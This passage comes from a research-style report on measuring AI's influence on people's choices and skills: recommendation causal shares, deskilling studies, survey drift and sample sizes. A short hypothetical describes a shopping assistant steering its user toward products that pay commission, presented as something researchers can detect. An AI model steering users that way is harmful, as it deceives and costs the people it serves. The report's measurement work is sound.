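To estimate how many clicks were of this kind, they looked for days when visits to one product rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. The second condition rules out cases like George Saunders's television appearance to promote a new book, which may also have made viewers curious about his older ones. If direct interest in the neighbouring products hasn't changed, the extra clicks on them probably come from people who wouldn't otherwise have looked. The team found over 4,000 products with suitable surges, and calculated:

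causal click rate = extra clicks on recommendations / extra visits to the product

Suppose a cookbook's web page usually gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on recommended books. A newspaper then mentions the cookbook, bringing 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so recommendations cause clicks on 3 percent of visits. At that rate, they caused three of the usual 12 clicks, or 25 percent. The other nine came from people who would have found the books anyway and clicked for convenience.

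The real results were similar. The causal rate was about 3 percent, and recommendations caused about a quarter of clicks. If the same fraction applied to all recommendation traffic on Amazon, the attributed share of 30 percent would correspond to a causal share of about 8 percent (0.30 × 0.25).

Sharma, Hofman and Watts regard this as an upper limit, because people would search harder if Amazon removed every recommendation at once. But they required steady interest in the neighbouring products, which favoured products with less appealing neighbours and so lowers the estimate. People who arrive in a surge may also differ from ordinary shoppers. The estimate comes from one kind of list, "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon did not tailor to the individual. It covers only page views, because encryption hid purchases, so it doesn't directly test the claim about 35 percent of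 sales.

Experiments that withhold recommendations measure this share more directly. Sharma, Hofman and Watts describe one from 2012, in which a Latin American shopping site randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not for a month. Users who saw them viewed 5 to 9 percent more pages, so recommendations caused about 5 to 8 percent of their page views (5/105 to 9/109). This is close to the Amazon estimate. In a study of 155,000 customers of a mobile games platform, personalised recommendations raised sales by at most 3.6 percent compared with an earlier period without any.

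Shoppers can still search a shop that has no recommendations, but a short-video feed without them would have almost nothing to show. To estimate how much viewing comes from recommendations, researchers therefore have to compare the feed with a substitute, such as one that shows the newest clips first, and the estimate depends on which substitute they choose.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared several replacements for Netflix's recommender. They used a statistical model of what people choose to watch each day:

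appeal of a title = match with the viewer's taste + bonus for being recommended + chance

The model estimates a person's taste from what they have already watched. The bonus depends on where the title appears on the home page, and the person can also choose to watch nothing. The team fitted the model to about 2 million American viewers over 35 days in early 2025, then simulated what they would have watched if a different method had chosen the recommended titles.

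| What fills the recommended places | Change in viewing | Change in concentration on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older kind of personalised algorithm | −4% | +37.5% |

"Viewing" here means the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. None of the simulations turns recommendations off, so these numbers don't measure the share of viewing that recommendations cause. In the simulations, Netflix keeps most of its audience even with random suggestions, but people might watch quite different things. The losses could also be larger in practice, since viewers would probably stop trusting a home page that made poor suggestions.

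Another of the team's calculations comes closer to a causal share. It compares the chance that people watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with the chance for an average viewer who gets no recommendation. The people Netflix targets were more likely to watch the title anyway, which explains 51.3 percent of the difference. The boost that a recommendation would give with any viewer explains 6.8 percent, and the extra boost with well-chosen viewers explains 41.9 percent. This suggests that somewhat less than half of a typical title's viewing among the people who see it recommended depends on the recommendation.

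Multiplying that by the 80 percent from 2015 wouldn't give a valid causal share for all of Netflix, because the older figure seems to include unfinished series, which Zielnicki and colleagues don't count as recommendations.

The model did fairly well in a separate test. Netflix made certain categories of title more prominent for eight randomly chosen groups of about a million users each, and the model's predictions of how viewing would shift correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. The basis for the main estimates is less certain. The 2025 paper says they rely on random variation in what Netflix recommends, but a later version says they rely on ordinary variation and assumes that this is as good as random once the model accounts for the viewer, the title and the viewing history. If Netflix's system uses information about viewers that the model lacks, the estimates will attribute to recommendations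 some viewing that would have happened anyway. All six researchers worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, and five have a financial stake in it.

Researchers outside a platform can also create simulated users, which are automated accounts that follow a script. One account might always play the top suggestion while another with the same history picks at random, and the researcher compares what the platform offers each next. This can show how a recommender responds to a given history, but it can't measure the causal share, because a scripted account has no tastes that would lead it to watch anything without recommendations.

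In 2019, YouTube began recommending "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories, less often. YouTube says that the time people in the United States spent watching these videos through recommendations then fell by 70 percent, counting only channels they didn't subscribe to. Some viewers may have searched for the same videos instead, so total viewing probably fell by less.

### What a high share means

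Recommendations save people a great deal of searching. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that a typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Without recommendations, a catalogue of about 7,000 titles is of little use to someone who gives up that quickly. In the film example, recommendations saved the man from searching for the 60 films he would have watched anyway. The other 20 may include the best films he saw all year, so a high causal share is not a loss in itself.

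The evidence that recommendations widen taste is mostly about whole audiences. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that personalised rankings spread viewing over roughly four times as many titles as a ranking by popularity. Zielnicki and colleagues found that moderately popular titles gained most from targeting, and that viewing would be far more concentrated if everybody were shown the same popular titles. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of viewing, which gives 1 if everyone watches the same title.

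An audience as a whole can watch a wide range of things while each member watches only a few. Suppose a service has two viewers who watch equal amounts, one only a crime series and the other only a western. Concentration, the sum of the squared viewing shares, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the service and 1 for each viewer. If a recommender reinforced both viewers' habits equally, the service's figure would not change. To find out whether recommendations narrow a person's taste, researchers have to calculate concentration for that person before and after the recommendations.

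Personalisation doesn't guarantee variety even across a whole audience. The older algorithm in the Netflix simulation also tailored its suggestions to each viewer, yet it concentrated viewing almost as much as a popularity list did. YouTube's hopeful example is a tennis fan who sees suggestions for jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos like jazz. How often this happens depends on the algorithm and on what the company sets it to maximise.

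Recommendations can also change what people want later. Zielnicki and colleagues built this into their model, since someone who watches a film about sport may become more likely to choose a series about sport. This makes the causal share harder to interpret over time. Suppose a service introduces Ana to Scandinavian crime dramas in January, and by December she looks for them herself. If an experiment hid one recommendation in December, she would watch the drama anyway, so the recommendation's causal share would be zero, although she might never have acquired the taste without the service. To measure this effect, researchers would have to withhold recommendations from some new users for months and compare their tastes with those of other new users.

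A person can also watch what a feed recommends and wish they hadn't. YouTube's engineers originally relied on clicks, and when they began considering watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent. They decided that watch time was an imperfect measure too, because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos, counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars, and uses a model to predict everyone else's ratings. Its description of this method doesn't give the proportion of watch time that is valued.

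In research by the Mozilla Foundation, YouTube users described watching "guilty pleasures", falling for clickbait and clicking by accident, and did not want more of the same. These accounts show that a platform can't treat every view as a considered choice, but they don't measure how much viewing people regret. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that years of work on recommendations reduced Netflix's cancellation rate. People who keep paying for a service presumably value it overall, though they could still regret many of the evenings they spend watching it.

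The most useful figure would show both how many choices recommendations caused and how many of those the person regretted. If the man who watched 100 films was glad of 15 of the 20 that recommendations caused and regretted five, the service considerably broadened his viewing and wasted little of his time. If he regretted 15, it mostly wasted his time. The attributed share would be 80 percent and the causal share 20 percent in both cases.

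### Who can measure it

Platforms are in the best position to measure these shares because they know what they showed each person, including what the person ignored, and can randomly vary what they show. Netflix does this routinely, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*. But platforms also decide which results to publish. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt removed the values from some of their charts for competitive reasons, and Zielnicki and colleagues kept their estimates for individual titles confidential.

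People can also donate their own data. The Amazon study depended on toolbar users who had agreed to share their browsing. Researchers could trace each click because Amazon put its source in the web address, but they might not be able to recover that information from a phone app. A viewing history alone is much less useful, because it may not show how someone found each video or what else was on the screen.

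The European Union's Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. It also requires those platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which researchers could compare with the version that does.

The number of people who choose the non-profiled feed would be poor evidence of what people want. Someone may keep the profiled feed because she likes it or because she has never opened the settings. Comparing people who switch with people who don't would also be misleading, since those who switch may already have been trying to use the platform less. A better study would recruit volunteers, ask a random half to use the non-profiled feed for a month, and collect logs and ratings from everyone. Its results would depend on what the platform put in the non-profiled feed,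 because a dull one would make profiling look more valuable.

### A hundred purchases by the steered chooser

The excluded person uses no AI, so her share of flats attributed to recommendations could be zero even while letting agents' software rejects all her applications. Recommendation shares measure what is shown to a person, so they don't capture her inability to reach a landlord.

For energy tariffs, the willing delegator and the dependent delegator would both have an attributed share of 100 percent. Their causal shares could also be identical, because both leave the choice to an assistant. The nominal decider's causal share for insurance would probably be high, since she would approve a different insurer just as quickly if her assistant proposed it. Her high share is a useful sign that she isn't weighing the proposals. The willing delegator reads the monthly summary and can overrule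 the assistant, so a high causal share may only mean that the assistant finds good tariffs she would have missed.

The steered chooser buys 100 products in a year, all from the three that his shopping assistant shows him each time. His attributed share is 100 percent, and it would be the same if the assistant honestly showed him the best three. If he would have bought 30 of the same products without any assistant, his causal share is 70 percent. It could be just as high with an honest assistant, because that assistant would find him better products than he could find himself.

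To detect the steering, a researcher has to compare the shopper's assistant with the same assistant ranking products without regard to commission. If 40 of the shopper's 100 purchases would then be different, the commissions caused those 40 choices, and the researcher can check whether the shopper paid more or got a worse product in each case. The provider could easily run this comparison by switching off the commission ranking for a random half of its customers. An outsider would need the provider's cooperation or a legal right to the data. Asking the shopper would not help, since people seldom notice this kind of influence.

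## How well people manage without AI

Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without the AI. It is one part of fallback capability, the practical ability to stop using a system and still get the task done acceptably. A provider can test whether people can still do a task themselves by switching off the whole assistant for some customers. Switching off only part of it can show how much the assistant steers people.

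The ability to manage without AI is worth having even if a person never uses it. Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant doubles its price. If she can still plan meals and write letters herself, she can refuse to pay, which gives the company a reason to treat her well. The same ability helps her judge the assistant's work while she uses it. If she no longer knows what a week's groceries should cost, she won't notice when it overspends.

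Services also fail without warning. In November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*).

### What people need in order to cope

Suppose a man's AI assistant has always handled his mother's claim for a care allowance. To renew the claim without it, he needs the skill to fill in the form correctly, knowledge such as the deadline and her reference number, a free afternoon or the money for an adviser, and an office where a clerk will still take the form. Even an excellent application could fail because the office has closed its counter. He could improve his skill with practice and get the knowledge from a sheet of notes, but he can't control whether the counter is open.

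Oh and colleagues studied ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea who tried to work without chatbots for four days. Several participants postponed or abandoned tasks, and many underestimated how long the work would take. Some were reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden, but two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot.

To measure skill, a researcher should remove every kind of help. To measure fallback capability, the researcher should remove only the AI, let people use any other help they really have, such as a neighbour, a manual or a telephone line, and record the time and cost.

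### Ways to test people without AI

The simplest design is to test people before they adopt an AI system and again later without it. This compares each person with their earlier self, but anything else that changed in the meantime can also affect the result.

Researchers can also study people who suddenly lose a system they rely on. This shows which tasks go wrong, but not whether people used to do them better. Oh and colleagues, for example, had no earlier measurements of their participants. *Beyond Code* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2025) is a larger study, based on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, and less experienced programmers improved. The study covered only a short period, and some programmers may have got round the ban or switched to other tools.

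Random assignment deals best with outside changes. The researcher gives AI to a random half of the participants for a while, then tests everyone without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the difference the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average result of people who had AI and lost it − average result of people who never had it

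If the averages are 62 and 70, the effect is −8. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people AI throughout a trial and others none, while the rest start or stop on staggered dates. This would show how the effect grows with exposure. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm.

How long people take to recover a skill also matters. Two people's test scores might both fall from 70 to 55, but one gets back to 70 after two evenings of practice and the other needs six months. The first is only rusty, while the second would find it hard to leave the system. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep testing them after the AI is removed.

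Any of these tests can fail if participants secretly use AI. In an early pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25 percent, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

### Experienced doctors

Researchers studied the loss of skill to machines long before chatbots. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites two studies. In one, people who used satellite navigation more tended to have worse spatial memory over three years (a correlation of −0.68). In the other, 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilot. The navigation result is only a correlation, and people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use navigation.

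The best-known recent study, by Budzyń and colleagues (summarised in detail in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*), concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower in the later period.

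In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

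The later group of patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly, which makes the fall more convincing. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell most at centres that started with higher rates. An unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to fall anyway, so this doesn't necessarily mean that better doctors lose more skill.

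A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
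|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from 24 percent lower odds to 12 percent higher, which makes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and they might have improved more in that time if they had never used AI. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

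The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the screen when software was marking growths. A doctor who switches between the two ways of working might carry that habit into examinations without AI, and lose it after a few weeks of working without the software.

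*Reply to Henry and East*, by the team behind a long Japanese study, also reports no evidence of lost skill and suggests that some doctors may have learned from the software. Those doctors used it for only some patients over about three years, so ordinary experience could have offset any loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews nine main studies of doctors and AI. Only the Polish study tested doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. Sánchez treats evidence of that kind as a signal to investigate, and that still seems right when the Norwegian results are included.

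### People who are still learning

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for the skill an experienced doctor can lose by relying on AI, and "never-skilling" for a beginner's failure to acquire that skill in the first place. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to study with or without AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised problems and then took an exam without laptops or notes. During the practice, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version designed to give hints without answers, and some had only their books.

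Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the book-only group in practice but 17 percent lower in the exam (about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32). Those with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, which is a good reason to test people instead of relying on their own ratings.

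Bastani and colleagues found that the main problem was probably that pupils asked the ordinary chatbot for answers instead of working them out. The chatbot's mistakes were less likely to be the main cause, even though only 51 percent of its answers were right. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) later supported this explanation. Its assistant had the correct solutions in advance, and people still did worse after losing it.

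Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, a randomly chosen group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, lost access to it without warning, and then were given three more problems.

| | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
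| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could pass this check by using the AI. In the second experiment, they used an unaided test at the start to select people, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the starting test. Those who asked for hints improved by five points, and those who never had AI improved by one point. But people chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers.

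People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the experiments probably show some missed practice and some loss of willingness to try. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, which suggests they were less willing to try, and the difference was significant in two of the three experiments. Participants received the same pay regardless of how well they did, and some may have resented losing an easy source of answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

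Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something for work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group, a slightly wider gap.

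The four people who had the AI write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The study doesn't show that anyone lost an existing skill, because the quiz covered material they had first seen less than an hour earlier.

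Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help with mathematics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the gains from the two kinds of hints didn't differ significantly. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor improved learning among 334 university students. AI seems to do the most harm when people use it instead of working things out themselves.

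In ordinary life, people can choose to let AI do the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study relied on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and whether someone was supervising the student, and did not assign anyone to use AI.

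Practice with AI may not make people better at checking facts without it either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people did better with AI's help, but their accuracy before they received help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over several weeks.

### Why a ratio can mislead

A researcher with both aided and unaided scores could divide the unaided score by the aided one. A ratio near 1 would seem to mean that a person hardly needs the AI, and a falling ratio that they are becoming dependent on it. For example, a man who scores 70 out of 100 for managing household bills alone and 80 with an assistant has a ratio of 0.875.

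| | Unaided | Aided | Unaided ÷ aided | Change from his own unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 80 | 0.88 | – |
| The assistant improves | 70 | 95 | 0.74 | 0 |
| He loses skill | 55 | 80 | 0.69 | −15 |
| He loses skill and uses the assistant less well | 55 | 63 | 0.87 | −15 |

The ratio falls sharply when the assistant improves, although he is as capable as before, and it falls to a similar level when he loses skill. In the last row he has lost just as much skill, but the ratio barely moves because he has also become worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes. As AI systems get better, the ratio will fall for almost everyone, including people who have lost no skill.

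Researchers should compare a person's unaided score with that person's own earlier unaided score. A comparison group helps show how much of any change is due to AI. Suppose the person's score fell by 15 points. If the scores of similar people who never used an assistant fell from 70 to 67 over the same period, perhaps because bills became more complicated, AI probably accounts for about 12 of the 15 points.

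Comparing a person's scores with their own earlier scores can't detect never-skilling, in which someone never learns a skill because AI has always done the task. A woman of 22 who has always left her bills to AI might score 40 now and 40 in three years. She has to be compared with people her age who learned to pay bills themselves. Data on AI adoption can't replace this comparison because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues, they mostly show people using skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones.

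Researchers should also report whether a score is high enough for the person to manage the task without AI. If 50 is the lowest score at which people can pay every bill on time, a man who has fallen from 70 to 55 has lost skill but can still cope. Losing another six points would matter much more, because he could no longer pay every bill on time.

### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

People can lose a skill without being disempowered, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars. A graduate student in the South Korean study didn't think learning to code was worth her time, because she was a researcher, not a developer. Oh and colleagues interpret their participants' difficulties as signs that people had adapted their work to a new technology, not that their skills had decayed.

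Giving up a skill can also produce better results. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without. Patients benefit from the higher detection rate whether or not their doctors could match it alone.

Sailors who stopped navigating by the stars had several other ways to find their position, and a driver whose navigation system fails can read road signs or ask someone. But a person who leaves their bills, letters and shopping to one company's assistant could lose help with all of them in the same outage. Some mistakes an assistant might make, such as choosing the wrong pension, are also much harder to notice than arriving in the wrong town.

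Some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that people who never understand fractions will struggle with algebra. The same could be true in adult life. For example, someone who has never kept to a weekly budget may find it hard to judge a mortgage.

The objection therefore holds for most individual skills, but it is much weaker when a person has no good alternative to the system, can't tell whether the system is working well, or needs the skill to learn something else they care about.

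### Choosing which skills to test

Researchers can't test every task a person might hand over, so they should start with what would go wrong during a week without the system, giving a missed rent payment priority over a dull dinner. They should then ask whether the person has another way to get each task done, and how soon the person would need it. A tax return can usually wait for an accountant, but an urgent message from a hospital needs attention right away.

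The skills needed to check an AI's work deserve priority even if the AI never fails completely. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because people can easily look up small syntax errors. They tested whether programmers could read code, find faults and understand the main concepts, and the AI group fell furthest behind at finding faults. For household bills, the equivalent skill is noticing that a company has charged twice, rather than adding up the figures.

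Skills also fade at different speeds. *The enrichment paradox* estimates that the fastest of the four declines it examined was about 25 times as fast as the slowest, with pilots' skills lasting well and recently learned exam material fading quickly. These estimates come from fitting a model to a few published results, so they are only a rough guide to how often to repeat a test. People should also have a say in how often each skill is tested, since a keen cook may care more about keeping her cooking skills than her budgeting skills.

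A test of how well a person handles bills without AI could use a folder of ten letters and a bank statement. One letter is a duplicate and another contains an overcharge. The person has an hour and a calculator to work out what is due this week, what looks wrong, and how much they can safely spend. The researcher needs a new set of equally difficult letters each time the person is tested, because people would remember the old ones.

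### What the tests show about the five people

The folder-of-letters test is most useful for the dependent delegator, who couldn't cope when his service failed for a week. He has scored about the same as the willing delegator on every questionnaire so far, but this test would distinguish them within an hour.

To find out why he scored low, the researcher could give him a list of his accounts, payment dates and useful telephone numbers, then test him again. If he copes, he mainly lacked information, and the assistant's provider could solve most of the problem by sending him an up-to-date list every month. If he still can't tell how much is safe to spend, he lacks a skill, and a month of practice would show whether he can get it back in a reasonable time.

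Nobody tested him three years ago, so he has no baseline score, but old bank statements could partly replace one. If he paid his bills on time for ten years before he had the assistant, he has probably lost an ability. If he always paid late, he may never have had that ability, and the assistant has given him something he lacked. He would be dependent on the assistant in both cases, but only the first would be deskilling.

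The willing delegator, a retired bookkeeper, would probably find the duplicate and the overcharge easily. Reading her monthly summary gives her some practice, but it would be sensible to test her again every year or two. She is confident that she could take over tomorrow, but this is a prediction and could slowly become untrue.

The nominal decider would also do well on a test without AI, because she has the skill and would be paying attention. Her score would show that she could go back to making her own decisions, but not that she considers them now. Planted errors are still the better test for her.

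For the steered chooser, the aided score is more revealing. Suppose independent judges give the products he picks from the full catalogue 75 out of 100 for quality and value, and those he picks with the assistant 65. The ratio of his unaided score to his aided score is 1.15, so he does better alone. He might still prefer to use the assistant to save time, but he would now know that he ends up with worse products.

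The excluded person has no AI to remove. She can search for flats, compare them and write a good application, so she would do well in a test of these skills. But she lacks a letting agent who will look at her application in person. A researcher could find out whether human review is available by asking each agent for it and recording how many agree, how long they take, and whether anyone has the authority to overrule the software.

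## Tracking change over years and across a population

Testing a person without AI can show whether he can still manage his bills. To learn whether a whole population is losing that ability, researchers have to repeat the same measures for years. During that time, people's standards and the meaning of the questions may change, and suitable comparison groups may disappear. Any of these changes could hide a real decline in agency or create the appearance of one.

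### People revise their standards

Response shift occurs when people's scores change in a way that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who rates his chronic back pain at five out of ten, where ten is the worst pain he can imagine. After an attack of renal colic, which is far worse, he rates the same back pain at three. People can also change their minds about which parts of life matter most, or about what a word means. Ana may once have thought "control over money" meant knowing what she owed, and later come to think it means her bills get paid.

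The usual remedy is the then-test, which asks people at the end of a study to rate their earlier selves again. Howard and colleagues proposed it in 1979 after studying a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants were judging themselves by a different standard than before. Suppose Ana rates her control over money at seven in both 2026 and 2029. If in 2029 she also re-rates her 2026 self at nine, she has lost two points by her current standard.

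The then-test relies on memory, and people partly reconstruct the past from their beliefs about how things change. Someone who thinks AI makes everybody helpless may remember having more control than she had. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* makes this kind of objection in its title. It is therefore safer to keep the original ratings too, and to repeat the anchoring vignettes used to measure people's say in politics.

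Response shifts can be large enough to affect survey results. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students rated their earlier performance lower in retrospect than they had at the time, by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. That made little difference to the evaluation of their teaching, but a shift half that size could conceal a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in a national survey. Vanier and colleagues note that questions requiring a judgement are especially prone to response shift, so "When did you last pay a bill yourself?" should be less affected than "How much control do you have?"

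### Questions change their meaning

In 2020, almost anyone who agreed with the survey statement "I can manage my household's bills" was describing their own ability. By 2030, many people who agree may be including what their AI assistant can do. The statement would then lack measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same underlying ability be equally likely to give a particular answer, whatever the year.

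Researchers can test whether a survey question has changed its meaning if they ask several questions about the same thing. Suppose a survey has six statements about managing money, one of which is about bills. In the first year, 60 percent of people with a certain pattern of answers to the other five agree with the statement about bills. Ten years later, 85 percent of people with the same pattern agree with it. The statement's meaning has probably changed, so the researcher fits a statistical model that treats it as a different question in each year and uses the other five to link the two surveys.

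Correcting for differences in how survey items work across groups can reverse a trend. *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic* compared about 60,000 college students from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that several items in a standard narcissism questionnaire did not work the same way in each group. Once the model allowed for this, narcissism had fallen slightly, by 0.27 standard deviations, despite claims of an epidemic.

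Other trends remain after this test. Nilsen, Stormark and colleagues (2024), in *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway*, examined 560,712 responses from teenagers and found that changes in how teenagers understood the questions had a negligible effect on the trend. The rise in girls' symptoms from 2014 therefore doesn't seem to come from girls interpreting the questions differently. Nilsen and colleagues also looked at 20 recent studies of similar trends, and only two reported testing for invariance over time. In one of those, from Finland, correcting for the lack of invariance made the rise steeper.

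The test can't check a survey that asks a single question, such as the ones about free choice and control over life. And if all six statements about money drifted in the same direction, the drift would show up in the model as a real change. Agreement between different kinds of evidence helps with both problems. *Investigating change across time in prevalence or association* gives the example of obesity, which has risen so much, and in so many kinds of study, that differences in measurement are very unlikely to explain the rise. A slow loss of agency may never be that obvious, which is a good reason to run some tests of unaided skill alongside the questionnaires.

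### Young people have no earlier score

A 22-year-old woman who has always left her bills to AI has no earlier score of her own, but researchers may have scores from people who were 22 in 2005. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes how to use such scores in a cross-temporal meta-analysis, a method Jean Twenge pioneered in 1997. The researcher picks an established scale, finds the papers and dissertations that used it, notes the average score for people of a given age in each, and plots the averages against the year. Twenge and her colleagues have applied this method to anxiety, self-esteem and narcissism. As the narcissism case shows, old and new scores are comparable only if the questions still measure the same thing.

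Comparing people of the same age avoids confusing the effects of AI with those of ageing. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* found that people who were 55 to 64 in 2006 gradually felt less in control as they aged. Yet people interviewed in 2018 generally reported more control than those interviewed in 2006. A researcher who followed only the first group might have attributed their decline to a new technology when it was mostly due to ageing.

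Researchers can't use archives to measure a skill that nobody tested. To find out how well people managed household bills before they had AI, researchers need to test adults who learned to do this without AI while there are still plenty of them.

### Comparison groups disappear

It can be hard to keep a group of people working without AI. From August 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 57 experienced software developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

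The results were hard to interpret as a consequence. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had been in an earlier study and 4 percent less for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, since the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. (It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which won't have helped.)

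A study of dependence would have a similar problem, because the people who refuse to give up their assistant for a month may be the ones who can't manage without it. METR's suggested remedies include shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. A well-paid hour working through a folder of letters would combine all three, and few people would refuse it, however attached they are to their assistant.

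A short test can't show how well people would have done if they had never used AI. Some people can't avoid AI even if they don't use it themselves, like the woman whose applications for flats go through letting agents' software. There may be no one in her city who is unexposed and could be compared with her. Researchers could instead compare cities where agents adopted the software in different years, provided they start collecting data before agents in the last of those cities adopt it.

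### How many people a survey needs

Suppose people's answers to a ten-point question about control have a standard deviation of two points. A fall of 0.1 standard deviations is then only 0.2 points. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (the power of the study) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for two separate samples, one before the change and one after:

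n in each sample = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

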